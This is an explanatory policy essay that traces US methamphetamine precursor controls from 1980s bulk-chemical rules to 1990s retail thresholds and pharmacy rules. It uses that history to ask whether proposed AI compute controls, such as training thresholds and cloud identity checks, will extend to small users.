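# Methamphetamine Precursor Controls, from Bulk Sales to Pharmacy Logs, as a Precedent for Controls on AI Compute

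## What precursor controls are, and why they bear on AI compute

Precursor controls are laws that license, record or limit trade in the chemicals from which people make illegal drugs. A precursor becomes part of the drug, but it usually has lawful uses too. In 1988 the United States passed a law on chemicals used to make methamphetamine, an addictive synthetic stimulant, and other illegal drugs. It imposed duties on companies that traded in bulk. By the end of 2006 customers had to show identification and sign a log to buy decongestant tablets that contained one of these chemicals.

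Since 2022 the US government has put controls on the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have proposed many more. Most of these measures concern very large quantities of computing power. The history of methamphetamine precursor controls bears on whether AI controls will extend to smaller quantities.

### Why control an input

A dual-use input is an item needed both for lawful trade and for making a harmful product. A government can prosecute people after they make the product, but by then a methamphetamine lab may already have caused harm. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the auditing arm of Congress, describes labs that explode, injure children and leave contamination that is dangerous and expensive to remove. The labs are also hidden, while the chemicals pass through companies that have addresses, sales records and licences to lose, so officials can find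 the trade in the chemicals much more easily than the trade in the drug.

The burden of this approach falls on people who have done nothing wrong. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency in charge, acknowledges this tension in its *Chemical Handler's Manual* (2022), which gives the aim as denying precursors to traffickers while ensuring an adequate supply for lawful markets. How far a government should put denying traffickers ahead of protecting lawful supply depends partly on how severe the harm could be. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that control in advance makes most sense where the damage would be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards.

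US law sorts these chemicals into two lists, as the Congressional Research Service's *Listed Chemicals and Federal Regulation of Controlled Substance Precursors* (2023) explains. A List I chemical has legitimate uses, is also used to make a controlled drug illegally, and is important to making that drug. A List II chemical meets the first two conditions but not the third. Many List I chemicals are precursors, while most List II chemicals are solvents and other processing chemicals with everyday uses. The two lists together had 47 chemicals, according to the manual.

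### Ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and the size of a lab

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant sold in cold and allergy medicines. Ephedrine, a close chemical relative, has long been available over the counter as an asthma remedy. Both are on List I. Methamphetamine producers wanted them because the two molecules are already very close to the finished drug, and according to GAO, people with little knowledge of chemistry could do the remaining work.

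A large methamphetamine lab, or "super lab", can produce more than 10 pounds of the drug in 24 hours, while a small lab produces less than 2 ounces, or 56 grams. Federal law now lets one person buy nine grams of pseudoephedrine in 30 days. Ten pounds is about 500 times that weight, and 2 ounces is about six times. A large lab therefore needs something like a wholesale supplier, but a small one can buy from shops, so limits on retail sales will mostly hurt small labs.

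Most of the labs that police found in the United States were small, but GAO reported a DEA estimate that Mexican trafficking organizations made about 80 percent of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed. A policy could therefore close thousands of labs and barely change the supply of the drug.

### The tools, from the wholesaler to the patient

Registration is the tool furthest from the individual buyer, who may never learn that it exists. Anyone who makes, imports, exports or distributes a List I chemical must generally register with DEA each year, and the agency can refuse or revoke the registration, for example after a drug felony. Dealers who handle only List II chemicals don't need to register.

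Dealers in chemicals on either list must keep records. Each record must contain the name and address of each party, the date, the chemical, the quantity and the form of packaging, according to Howery's *Chemical Registration Investigations*, a slide deck from DEA's chemical section.

A quantity threshold determines which sales trigger these duties. DEA can apply the threshold to the total of several transactions, which makes the duties harder to avoid by splitting an order. Where the agency has set no threshold, sales of any size trigger the duties. A government can change who is covered by changing one number. But thresholds are crude because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a line at a single point.

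Suspicious-order reports rely on the seller's judgement. A dealer must tell DEA about any order that involves an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or anything else that suggests an illegal use. The buyer need not know about the report.

Identity checks require the buyer to take part. DEA's *Proof of Identity (Know Your Customer)* (2023) requires a dealer to verify that a business customer exists, for example by checking its licence, searching online and confirming its location. An individual, or anyone paying cash, must provide a signature, a driver's licence and one other form of identification. The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking, where such rules are used against money laundering, and it is also the usual name for proposals that cloud-computing companies should verify who rents their machines.

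A purchase limit goes further because it restricts buyers who are not under suspicion. The 2005 Act introduced the present limits of 3.6 grams in a day and nine grams in 30 days. It also required shops to keep the medicine out of customers' reach and to log each buyer's name, address, signature and purchase.

Staff at one shop cannot see the sales recorded in another shop's paper logbook. A stop-sale system links the logs electronically and prompts staff to refuse a sale that would take the customer over the limit. The main American example is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx).

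A prescription requirement, which Oregon and Mississippi adopted for pseudoephedrine, is the control that acts most directly on the individual. Patients must first get a doctor to prescribe the drug, whereas under the other tools an adult with identification can buy a modest amount for any lawful reason.

### Compute in brief

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs an AI model. Sastry and colleagues, researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities, treat it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data, code and finished models almost for free, but chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and a few companies dominate key steps in their production. That is the main case for governing AI through compute, and it resembles the case for controlling methamphetamine through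 its precursors.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, much as grams measure the size of a pseudoephedrine sale. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act sets one of 10^25.

An AI chip is a high-end processor suited to this work. Nvidia's H100, a common example, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. At 30 percent of that speed, which Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, a single H100 would need more than 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of all kinds.

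A cluster is a set of chips that work as one system, typically thousands in a data center with fast connections between them. The 2023 executive order required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

A model learns from data during training. Inference means running the trained model, which happens each time somebody asks it a question. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that inference uses most AI compute overall. Amazon's cloud business put its own inference share at 90 percent, in a figure that Sastry and colleagues cite. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can also run it on much cheaper hardware than training required. A rule about inference could therefore affect everyone who uses AI, rather than the few developers affected by a rule about training.

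### The question

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence how AI develops. Its supporters generally say that monitoring can be limited to large training clusters. The first safeguard that Sastry and colleagues recommend is to exclude small-scale compute. They calculated that 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million to rent, more than any "individual consumer, or even university lab or start-up" could afford. If anything, this estimate was too low, because the calculation in their footnote is for a run of about GPT-4's size, which is a fifth of 10^26 FLOP.

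In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argue that developers prefer one big interconnected cluster to scattered machines, so cloud companies already know about the large orders and could check those customers without burdening anyone else.

This is convincing as a description of what these authors want, but weaker as a forecast. Precursor control is a reason for doubt, because it spread from bulk sales to retail sales. The 1988 law exempted over-the-counter medicines, but by 2006 people buying those that contained precursors had to sign logbooks.

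Sastry and colleagues prefer a comparison with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades with a good deal of success. But ordinary customers almost never buy uranium, so its history is little help in judging whether a control will spread to them. Pseudoephedrine is a better comparison for that question because it has millions of ordinary customers.

The supporters acknowledge the problem. The same paper warns that consumer hardware and dangerous AI computation may become harder to separate, and it reports sceptics' worry that a high threshold for customer checks will eventually cover much of the industry. The more recent *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more direct. It identifies two trends that reduce the regulated quantity: better algorithms need less compute for the same dangerous capability, and better hardware fits the same compute into smaller facilities.

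Governments do not have to follow the trend all the way. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that compute-based control will become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. A government might then try to register graphics cards, or give up on compute and regulate something else.

For compute, the equivalent of the move from the chemical warehouse to the pharmacy would be registration, identity checks or limits that reach individuals, small firms or single chips. A lower threshold would not be enough by itself. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP brings in more companies, but a company that can afford such a run is still a long way from a customer with a cold. Each tool of precursor law has a possible counterpart for compute, which could stay with large companies or reach small buyers:

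| Tool | Confined to bulk | Extended to retail |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Licences for chip distributors and large cloud providers | Registration of anyone who owns an AI chip |
| Record-keeping | Records of very large training runs | A log of every chip sale or cloud rental |
| Threshold | An amount only large companies reach | An amount a small firm reaches in ordinary work |
| Suspicious-order report | Reports on unusual orders for whole clusters | Reports on the usage of individual customers |
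| Identity check | Verification of companies that rent clusters | Identification from anyone who rents one chip |
| Purchase limit | A cap on chips per country or large company | A cap on chips or rental hours per person |
| Stop-sale system | Shared records of the largest customers | Automatic refusal once a person's total across providers passes the limit |
| Prescription | A permit for the largest training runs | Outside approval before a person may rent or buy |

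Some existing proposals have features of both bulk controls and pharmacy logs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud providers log all access under each user's identity, compare names with global watchlists and refuse unverified users. This closely resembles a pharmacy log, but providers would have to verify users and refuse unverified ones only above a compute threshold, so the proposal belongs with bulk controls as long as that threshold stays high.

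Tracking is another borderline case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses Egan and Heim's scheme, in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. It also points out that a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work across several. The natural remedy is to pool the providers' records. Pooled records are the basis of a stop-sale system, though here too, whether the system affected small customers would depend on the threshold.

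*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the clearest example of a limit at retail scale. It considers a cap on the hardware that any actor may own and use, with an example equivalent to five H100s, or 16 of the older A100s. Many university labs and small companies would run into such a cap. The paper models the cap to estimate its effect on research rather than to argue for it, and finds that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

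Controls could also apply to inference. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests restricting who can run queries on AI models, which queries they can run and at what scale, along with checks on who can access frontier systems through the cloud. The proposal is aimed at US adversaries, but such rules would apply to people who have never trained a model or bought a chip. If they covered ordinary accounts, they would regulate individuals as directly as the controls at the pharmacy counter do.

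## 1986 to 1995: bulk chemicals are regulated and medicines are exempt

### Haislip's plan

Gene Haislip, the DEA official who designed the first US chemical controls, took the idea from a campaign against Quaalude, a sedative that many Americans abused around 1980. In a 2005 interview with the public television series *Frontline*, he recalled that lawful US production was about 7 tons a year and that officials had seized 7 tons in three or four weeks. The illegal tablets came from Colombia, which did not produce the active ingredient. Haislip traced the ingredient to Hungary, Germany, Austria and China, and took his evidence to each country until the supply stopped. Suo (2004), in *Lobbyists and loopholes*, an investigation for *The Oregonian*, adds that Congress banned US sales of the prescription version, which only one company made. By 1984 the drug had almost disappeared from the United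 States.

Haislip wanted to do the same to the rest of the illegal drug trade. Under the plan he sketched in 1985, everyone who handled a drug-related chemical would register with DEA, companies would report every transaction from the factory to the final use, and his office would have to approve imports and exports. The first resistance came from inside DEA. Congress had earlier required reports on every sale of a chemical used to make PCP, a hallucinogen, and the paperwork had overwhelmed the agency. Haislip therefore settled for requiring companies to keep records and show them to agents on demand. He also cut the list from dozens of chemicals to 14. He kept pseudoephedrine on it, although methamphetamine producers were using ephedrine at the time, because DEA chemists knew that pseudoephedrine would work just as well.

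Haislip told Frontline that methamphetamine suited this approach especially well because it depended on relatively few chemicals with relatively few lawful uses. He was right about the number of chemicals. Pseudoephedrine did have few lawful uses, but a very large number of people took it, because it was the leading ingredient in cold medicines, a $3 billion market. Quaalude had been an easier case because hardly anyone in the United States had a reason to defend the powder once Congress had banned the prescription tablets.

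Accounts differ on whether the plan applied to individual customers. PBS's *The Meth Epidemic*, publicity for the Frontline film, describes customers registering at the counter and limits on how much they could buy. Suo describes only record-keeping by companies. His version is more detailed and closer to the law that eventually passed, and the publicity may have mistakenly attributed the pharmacy rules of the 2000s to the 1980s plan. In both accounts, though, the first bill covered finished medicines as well as powder. The later extension to retail therefore partly revived controls that DEA had given up, so it is a less straightforward example of a narrow control that grew.

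### The medicine makers' objections

Allan Rexinger represented the Proprietary Association, the trade group for makers of nonprescription medicines. He learned of the proposal in September 1986 by reading the Congressional Record, after Senator Robert Dole had introduced it as an addition to a large drug bill. He later told Suo that he took a packet of Sudafed, a pseudoephedrine medicine, to Dole's office and told an aide that the bill had just made it illegal. He was exaggerating, since the bill required only records. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed sales of pseudoephedrine without a prescription only since 1976, and he feared that DEA would eventually reverse that decision. Oregon and Mississippi did eventually require prescriptions.

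In his own interview with Frontline, Rexinger argued that pseudoephedrine was among the safest and most effective ingredients for a cold, so the law had to keep it available to consumers while keeping it away from criminals. He also objected to how DEA had handled the bill. He said the agency had drafted it without consulting the companies and barely returned their calls, and he felt it had treated them "just like a Colombian drug lord". The companies shared DEA's aim, he said, and would have helped if anyone had asked.

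Haislip thought much of this lobbying was legitimate. In his view, the companies saw the lawful trade but never the harm that law enforcement saw, and the two sides distrusted each other. He also said most of the opposition came from pill makers, and much less from makers of bulk chemicals.

Rexinger first succeeded in delaying the chemical controls. The drug law of October 1986 left them out and called for a DEA study instead. He then appealed to the White House, which arranged a meeting between the agency and the industry. He told Suo that the White House "basically intervened on our behalf", but in the Frontline interview he said it had only urged officials to talk to the companies. Haislip remembered the meeting but said that, as far as he could tell, political pressure through the White House had failed.

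The pressure seems to have worked. In April 1987 the Attorney General sent Congress a new proposal, which Suo found identical to the old one except for a 31-word exemption. The exemption lifted the controls on any listed chemical once a company had made it into a lawful drug product. Sellers of ephedrine pills would therefore not have to keep the records required of importers of ephedrine powder.

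Haislip accepted the exemption because he did not want to risk the whole law over it. His scientists had told him producers might turn to the pills, but nobody was sure, and he reasoned that DEA could go back to Congress if they did. He later called the decision a mistake. Rexinger defended the bargain as a modest first step and said its critics expected people to predict the future.

Some people at the time predicted the problem with exempting medicines. When Haislip testified to a House subcommittee in September 1987, members asked why he had not proposed something stronger, such as computerized tracking of every chemical sale. Representative Larry Smith asked what a "modest approach" had to do with the reality of drug enforcement. The committee then asked DEA's head, John Lawn, whether traffickers could get the same chemicals from exempt pills. Lawn said this was possible but "highly unlikely".

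Hugh McManus, a prosecutor from San Diego, told Congress the opposite. He had watched producers in California switch to unregulated chemicals after the state restricted ephedrine in 1987, and he expected them to do so again. His bill would have made sellers report every sale of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in any form, including cold pills. It would also have let the DEA add substitutes without a new law. Congress passed Haislip's version without these changes. On the available evidence, McManus had the better argument, but his bill would have required reports to the government on millions of cold sufferers' purchases before anyone had shown that producers were using the pills.

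### The 1988 Act

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 took effect on August 1, 1989. According to DEA's short history *U.S. Chemical Control*, it covered 12 precursors, eight "essential chemicals" such as solvents, and machines for making tablets and capsules. Companies had to keep records of transactions and report imports and exports. According to DEA's intelligence report *Methamphetamine* (1994), they had to keep the records for four years, report suspicious orders, and check two forms of identification for sales at or above a set threshold.

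The controls included an identity check from the start, but only for bulk buyers. Even this shocked the trade. Haislip recalled a chemical company's representative objecting that his firm took orders by telephone and did not know who was calling. Haislip replied that the firm no longer did business that way.

The threshold for ephedrine was 1 kilogram, applied to a customer's total purchases in a calendar month. DEA's *Elimination of Threshold for Ephedrine* (1994), a federal rule, put this at more than 48,000 tablets of 25 milligrams. That is more than the 40,000 that simple division gives, because each tablet contains ephedrine as a salt and the threshold counted only the ephedrine itself, about 20.5 milligrams per tablet. A person taking six tablets a day would need about 22 years to finish 48,000.

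The threshold had no effect on tablets at first, because the exemption covered them in any quantity. But even without the exemption, the 1988 Act would have been much looser than the later pharmacy rules, because the threshold was far above any amount a patient would have bought.

The early results looked good. By DEA's count, its seizures of illegal labs fell 61 percent in the first three years, and reported injuries from illegally made drugs fell almost 60 percent. Haislip recalled that producers were trying to burgle chemical suppliers, and that a kilogram of ephedrine sold on the street for almost as much as a kilogram of cocaine.

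The figures in the 1994 intelligence report make the controls look less effective. Agents seized 652 methamphetamine labs in 1989 and 288 in 1992, but the number in which they found or suspected the use of ephedrine fell only from 219 to 206. Most of the fall was among labs that used an older precursor or whose precursor nobody had identified. Some of the labs with unidentified precursors in 1989 must have used ephedrine, so the true number of ephedrine labs probably fell too, though by less than the drop in total seizures suggests.

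Emergency-room cases involving methamphetamine fell by about half, from 2,275 in the six months ending in March 1989 to 1,155 in the six months ending in March 1992. Part of this fall came before the Act was in force. Cases rose by 52 percent in the six months after March 1992.

### From powder to tablets

Producers found the exemption almost immediately. Suo describes Nationwide Purveyors, a Pittsburgh company that had been sending ephedrine powder in 55-pound barrels to a supplier of California's large labs. As soon as powder sales required records, the company began shipping exempt tablets instead. Courts eventually convicted the company, its owner and others of supplying about 4 metric tons of ephedrine over two years.

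Other sellers advertised tablets in national magazines, in bottles of 100 and 1,000, with discounts for large orders. In one investigation in Salt Lake City, undercover agents told sellers they would use the tablets to make methamphetamine, and the sellers still sold them 2.7 million. Those tablets contained about 56 times the amount of the drug that would have triggered the rules if sold as powder.

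Knowingly supplying a drug producer was already a crime and remained one, but the exemption removed the paper trail. A mail-order firm that never met its customers could plausibly deny knowing why they wanted the tablets, and prosecutors had no sales records to contradict it. The U.S. Department of Justice later acknowledged that tablet distributors were rarely prosecuted in those years.

Bulk buyers of other chemicals also found ways around the identity check. In California, traffickers recruited people with genuine identification to buy another regulated chemical, and paid some of them $50 each. This was an early form of the pooled buying that later defeated limits at pharmacies. One seller's records showed several people using the same address and repeat customers arriving in a different vehicle each time, but the company did not report them as suspicious. The law had produced useful records,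 but it left the decision to report to a business that profited from the sales.

When California began to require licences for sales of this chemical in 1993, the president of one supplier set up a company in Nevada that sold 800 pounds in its first three days. The National Institute of Justice's *Precursor and Essential Chemicals in Illicit Drug Production*, a 1993 guide for police, describes the same movement to states with weaker rules as a general pattern.

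### The 1993 Act and the six-tablet packet

Haislip needed three years to close the tablet exemption, because he again had to negotiate with Rexinger's group. The price of its agreement was that pseudoephedrine pills stayed exempt. The *Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993* became law in December of that year and took effect in April 1994. It made four changes that matter here:

- It ended the exemption for medicines in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient, or in which any other was present in a medically insignificant amount.
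- It required dealers in List I chemicals to register with DEA. Under the 1988 Act any company could enter the trade as long as it kept records.
- It allowed the government to remove the exemption from other medicines by regulation, if it found that people were diverting them to make illegal drugs.
- It made thresholds optional, so that the rules could reach every sale of a chemical.

The third of these was a weaker version of what McManus had asked for in 1987. DEA no longer needed a new law for each new medicine, but it needed evidence of diversion and could normally act only against the narrowest type of product that the evidence covered. A manufacturer could also apply to have the exemption restored. These conditions protected lawful sellers from controls based on speculation, but they also meant that the agency would usually act after illicit producers had switched to a new product.

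The fourth change extended the law to small buyers within a year. In March 1994, DEA proposed abolishing the ephedrine threshold because producers were already buying amounts far below 1 kilogram. Investigators had found people going from one gas station or convenience store to the next, buying out the stock until they had enough for a batch. They bought bottles of 24 tablets and even packets of six.

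Seven organizations commented on the proposal. BDI Pharmaceuticals, which sold ephedrine tablets, made the most detailed case against it. BDI argued that shops would stop selling the product if staff had to spend ten minutes recording each sale, and that people with asthma would suffer. It also doubted that methamphetamine producers would pay retail prices of $3,000 to $9,000 for 48,000 tablets.

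The DEA answered that a record took about one minute on average, and that the ten-minute figure referred to a different and much rarer kind of report. The agency added that even retail tablets were a cost-effective source at the street price of methamphetamine. The FDA and the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy supported the proposal, and the association pointed out that other asthma medicines were available.

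The commenters also suggested compromises. BDI proposed a limit of 2.5 grams per sale for shops that stocked only small packages. Another company proposed thresholds of 61 tablets per sale and 6,000 per month, a third wanted 12,000 per month, and a fourth asked for an exemption for packages of six or 42 tablets. DEA rejected all of them because US labs worked in small batches and bought from many kinds of outlet. DEA's objection was sound, since such a lab could have stayed below most of these limits by visiting several shops. The same objection applies to limits on individual purchases, like those Congress later adopted, unless shops share their records.

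Once the rule took effect on November 10, 1994, a gas station that sold six ephedrine tablets had to record the sale. The final rules eased this requirement only for prescription products, for which ordinary medical records were enough, as DEA's *Contents of Records and Reports* (1994) explains. The identity check had depended on the same threshold as the record-keeping requirement, so on a plain reading it now applied to every buyer.

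For ephedrine-only tablets, the government lowered the threshold from 48,000 tablets to a single packet in one step, more than a decade before customers had to sign for cold medicine. That they were treated differently from cold medicine probably had a lot to do with who was affected. They were a small product sold largely at truck stops, convenience stores and liquor stores. Rexinger's association was not among the seven commenters, and its members' cold medicines remained exempt.

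### The supply disruption of 1995

Tablets were only one source. Mexican organizations had also begun to buy ephedrine powder overseas, where US record-keeping rules did not apply. Haislip watched customs seizures on the border grow from a few kilograms to 1,000 at a time but could not find where the ephedrine was coming from. In March 1994, a customs officer in Dallas inspected a plane from Switzerland and found 3.4 metric tons of ephedrine bound for Mexico City. The shipment led investigators to brokers in Switzerland and suppliers in India and the Czech Republic, and all three countries soon tightened their export controls.

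Estimates of this trade vary widely. Haislip spoke of 70 metric tons shipped to Mexico. Suo gives 170 metric tons in less than two years. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarizes reporting by *The Oregonian*, puts the amount blocked or seized at about 200 tons over 18 months. The estimates may differ partly because some count deliveries and others count interceptions.

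DEA acted against domestic suppliers at the same time. In spring 1995, its agents used five tractor-trailers to empty the warehouse of Clifton Pharmaceutical, a Pennsylvania pill maker. The owner had supplied traffickers with as much as 70 metric tons of ephedrine tablets. The detailed rules on registration followed that August, according to DEA's *Implementation of the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993* (1995).

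Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened when the supply of precursors broke down in mid-1995. They compared data from before and after the disruption on the price and purity of methamphetamine, hospital and treatment admissions, drug use among arrestees, and arrests and crime. Tastes and policing usually change slowly, so a sudden change in several measures at once is good evidence that the loss of supply caused it.

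The break was very large. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent and treatment admissions by 35 percent. Methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55 percent, and felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by half. Few drug enforcement actions have had measured effects this large. Pollack notes in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that researchers seldom get real evidence about attempts to cut off supply.

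The effects did not last. The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. By then producers were replacing ephedrine with pseudoephedrine tablets, which Congress had left exempt.

Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even though methamphetamine use among arrestees had more than halved. This weakens the argument that precursor controls prevent theft and violence, since it seems that many arrestees who used methamphetamine would have committed their crimes without it. However, *Precursor to crime*, a later thesis on the same question, points out that the finding rests on data from California alone. The disruption also lasted only months, so it provides little evidence of what a permanent reduction in supply would do.

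The study also cannot show which part of the policy worked. The end of the ephedrine threshold, the raid on Clifton, the foreign export controls and the registration rules all came within about a year. The speed of the collapse suggests that losing large suppliers mattered more than record-keeping at gas stations, which had been compulsory since the previous November. If so, the best-documented success in precursor control came from action against bulk supply and is weak evidence for controls on small buyers.

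In the conclusion to their paper, which Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". When a few companies provide most of an input, the government can remove a large share of it by stopping those few. Dobkin and Nicosia doubt that the same approach would work for cocaine or heroin, which have less centralized sources of supply.

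How long the advantage lasts depends on which part of the market is concentrated. Suo reports that only nine factories in the world made most of the ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. A new factory is hard to set up, but a trafficker who loses one broker or pill maker can look for another, or for another chemical from the same factories. The 1995 action removed intermediaries but left a large lawful trade in pseudoephedrine, which the factories could keep supplying and methamphetamine producers could keep buying from. Chip production is also concentrated, which is encouraging for people who want to govern AI through chips, but only if they can control what leaves the factories without policing every reseller.

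## 1995 to 2003: thresholds fall to the size of a retail purchase

### DEA's proposal for cold medicine

As ephedrine became scarce in 1995, methamphetamine producers turned to pseudoephedrine tablets. That October, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used its power under the 1993 Act to propose ending the tablets' exemption in *Removal of Exemption for Certain Pseudoephedrine Products* (1995). Producers had used pseudoephedrine in at least 11 percent of the methamphetamine labs that DEA helped seize in 1994, and in 22 percent of those it helped seize in 1995 through mid-September.

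The proposal covered tablets, capsules and powders that contained pseudoephedrine alone or with ingredients such as antihistamines. Liquids, soft capsules and tablets with a painkiller stayed exempt because DEA judged them harder to misuse. The threshold would fall from 1 kilogram, or more than 20,000 ordinary 60-milligram tablets, to 24 grams, or 488 tablets. DEA based the 24 grams on what a patient would take in 120 days at the maximum dose. The proposal would also exempt the country's roughly 750,000 retailers from registering if they sold only smaller amounts, face to face.

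The new threshold applied to each sale separately. A year earlier, DEA had refused to set a per-sale limit for ephedrine tablets, reasoning that producers went from shop to shop. Producers could do the same with pseudoephedrine. The most likely reason for the change is the number of people who bought pseudoephedrine lawfully. DEA later wrote that its rule went to "extreme lengths" to keep pseudoephedrine available, a concern it had not shown for ephedrine tablets.

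### The evidence and the objections

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) received 17 comments. Some said it had too little evidence of diversion, and others said the problem was mail-order firms, not shops. DEA replied in its August 1996 final rule, *Removal of Exemption for Certain Pseudoephedrine Products*. By then it had full-year figures for 1995, which showed that at least 28 percent of 327 seized labs had used pseudoephedrine.

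It also described a customer who asked a pharmacist for 300 tablets, then 10,000, then 50,000. Investigators found that he had ordered another 220,000 from three nearby pharmacies and had given a different reason at each. A pharmacy in California bought 550,000 tablets in three months for a man who never gave an address or telephone number. One retailer sold 70,000 pounds of tablets in eight months. The mail-order cases included a company, probably Clifton Pharmaceutical, that had bought 191 metric tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 17 months.

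These cases prove that producers got pseudoephedrine from shops, but most involved wholesale quantities. In one of the few smaller cases, buyers spent about $800 at four branches of the same chain. A threshold per sale would catch the man with the 50,000 tablets but could miss these buyers.

One commenter argued that small packets cost too much to be worth diverting, but DEA had checked retail prices and concluded that even the most expensive brands would be a cost-effective source. Other commenters feared that DEA would add up each customer's purchases over a month. They expected that shops would then have to keep the medicine behind the counter and record every sale, and that many would stop stocking it. DEA answered that they had misread the proposal, which required neither counter storage nor sales records, though federal law required both ten years later.

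Retailers also complained that they would have to train staff to recognize a sale above the threshold. DEA thought this would be easy, since a customer would need more than 20 packets of 24 tablets to reach 24 grams. It doubled the threshold to 48 grams anyway, a level at which cashiers would almost never have to think about the rule. The new figure had little to do with medical need, since 48 grams was 976 tablets, or eight months' supply of a medicine whose label told patients to see a doctor if they were no better after seven days.

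The rule was due to take effect on October 7, 1996. Four days earlier, a new Act of Congress declared it "null and void", so the 48-gram threshold never applied.

### The 1996 Act and the blister pack

The *Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996* ended the exemption for medicines containing pseudoephedrine or phenylpropanolamine, another decongestant, and for "combination" products that mixed ephedrine with other active ingredients. Wholesalers had to register, and their threshold remained 1 kilogram. The threshold for shops and mail-order firms was 24 grams in a single transaction. The limit on combination ephedrine products applied immediately, while sellers of pseudoephedrine had a year to prepare.

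The Act then exempted most cold medicine. It defined an "ordinary over-the-counter" product as one sold in packages of no more than 3 grams, or 61 tablets of 60 milligrams, and sealed in blister packs with at most two tablets to a blister. Liquids qualified if the package was small enough. Sales of these products by ordinary shops were not regulated transactions, so the 24-gram threshold applied mainly to loose tablets in bottles.

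Congress also made the exemption hard to remove. DEA could extend the 24-gram limit to blister packs only after holding a public hearing and showing that methamphetamine producers were widely using the packs as a significant source. Isolated or infrequent cases did not count. DEA would also have to consult the health department about the effect on patients and report its evidence to Congress. Even then, it could not set the limit below 24 grams. By comparison, the 1993 Act had let DEA abolish the ephedrine threshold within months. A shop that broke the 24-gram limit would get a warning letter for the first violation and a fine of up to $5,000 for the second.

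Members of Congress justified the exemption by pointing to the needs of customers and shopkeepers. A DEA rule in the Federal Register (2004) quotes their speeches. Senator Joe Biden said the bill restricted bulk sales while leaving consumers access to useful products. Representative Frank Riggs said it would not impose "onerous recordkeeping requirements at the retail level". But Senator Charles Grassley complained that some chemical companies had tried to create safe harbors so large that criminals could buy huge quantities at the corner drugstore without anyone reporting it.

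Companies also claimed that blister packs were no use to producers, who would have to open them two tablets at a time. This was a reasonable guess, but DEA had already found that price would not deter producers. They also had good reason to put up with opening the packs, because methamphetamine was worth much more than the cold medicine used to make it.

### Mail-order reports and suspicious orders

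Customers who bought by post had no such protection. From October 1996, a company that shipped any amount of ephedrine, pseudoephedrine or phenylpropanolamine to a customer had to tell DEA each month who had bought it, how much, in what form and where it went. DEA was therefore collecting the names of individual buyers of cold medicine ten years before federal law required pharmacy logbooks, though only for mail-order sales, which were a small part of the market.

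In its 2002 final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996*, DEA explained why it wanted this information. Traffickers placed small, innocent-looking orders with many companies, or had several people order to the same address. No single seller could see the pattern, but DEA could find it by comparing the reports. But the reports also covered patients whose pharmacies mailed their prescriptions. Commenters objected that this breached medical confidentiality, and DEA replied that it had no choice under the statute.

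The Act also tried to make suspicious-order reports less dependent on the seller's judgement. It set up a task force of police, regulators and companies to propose numerical tests for a suspicious order, based on its size, its frequency and how far it departed from the customer's earlier orders. Under a separate provision, if DEA notified a company that a customer was using its products to make drugs, and the company was still supplying that customer two weeks later, a court would presume the company had acted recklessly. The penalty could reach $250,000 for a first violation.

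### How DEA applied the Act

DEA's final rule took effect in April 2002, more than five years after the Act, although most of the Act's requirements had applied since 1996 or 1997. The main choice left to DEA was whom to register. It estimated that there were 750,000 retailers and about 3,500 wholesalers, and that the two groups handled roughly equal amounts of the medicines. Registering the retailers would have cost them over $190 million at the start and about $87 million a year afterwards. The wholesalers would have paid about $2 million at the start, and DEA later cut their fee from $595 to $116. DEA required the wholesalers to register and exempted the retailers, regardless of how the medicines they sold were packaged.

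One commenter objected that Congress had exempted only blister packs and that DEA had no authority to put industry's convenience ahead of the law. DEA replied that other statutes required it to keep burdens on small businesses low. It interpreted the retail exemption broadly, treating a vending machine as a "face-to-face" seller, and dropped a plan to move combination ephedrine products behind the counter.

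DEA was much stricter with wholesalers. Some asked it to exempt any distributor that bought less than 1 kilogram of pseudoephedrine a month. DEA called such an exemption a potentially fatal flaw, because anyone could obtain about 2 pounds a month without a background check. It had obtained at least 33 criminal convictions of wholesalers since October 1997. One national operation led to more than 170 arrests and the seizure of products containing over 12 tons of pseudoephedrine.

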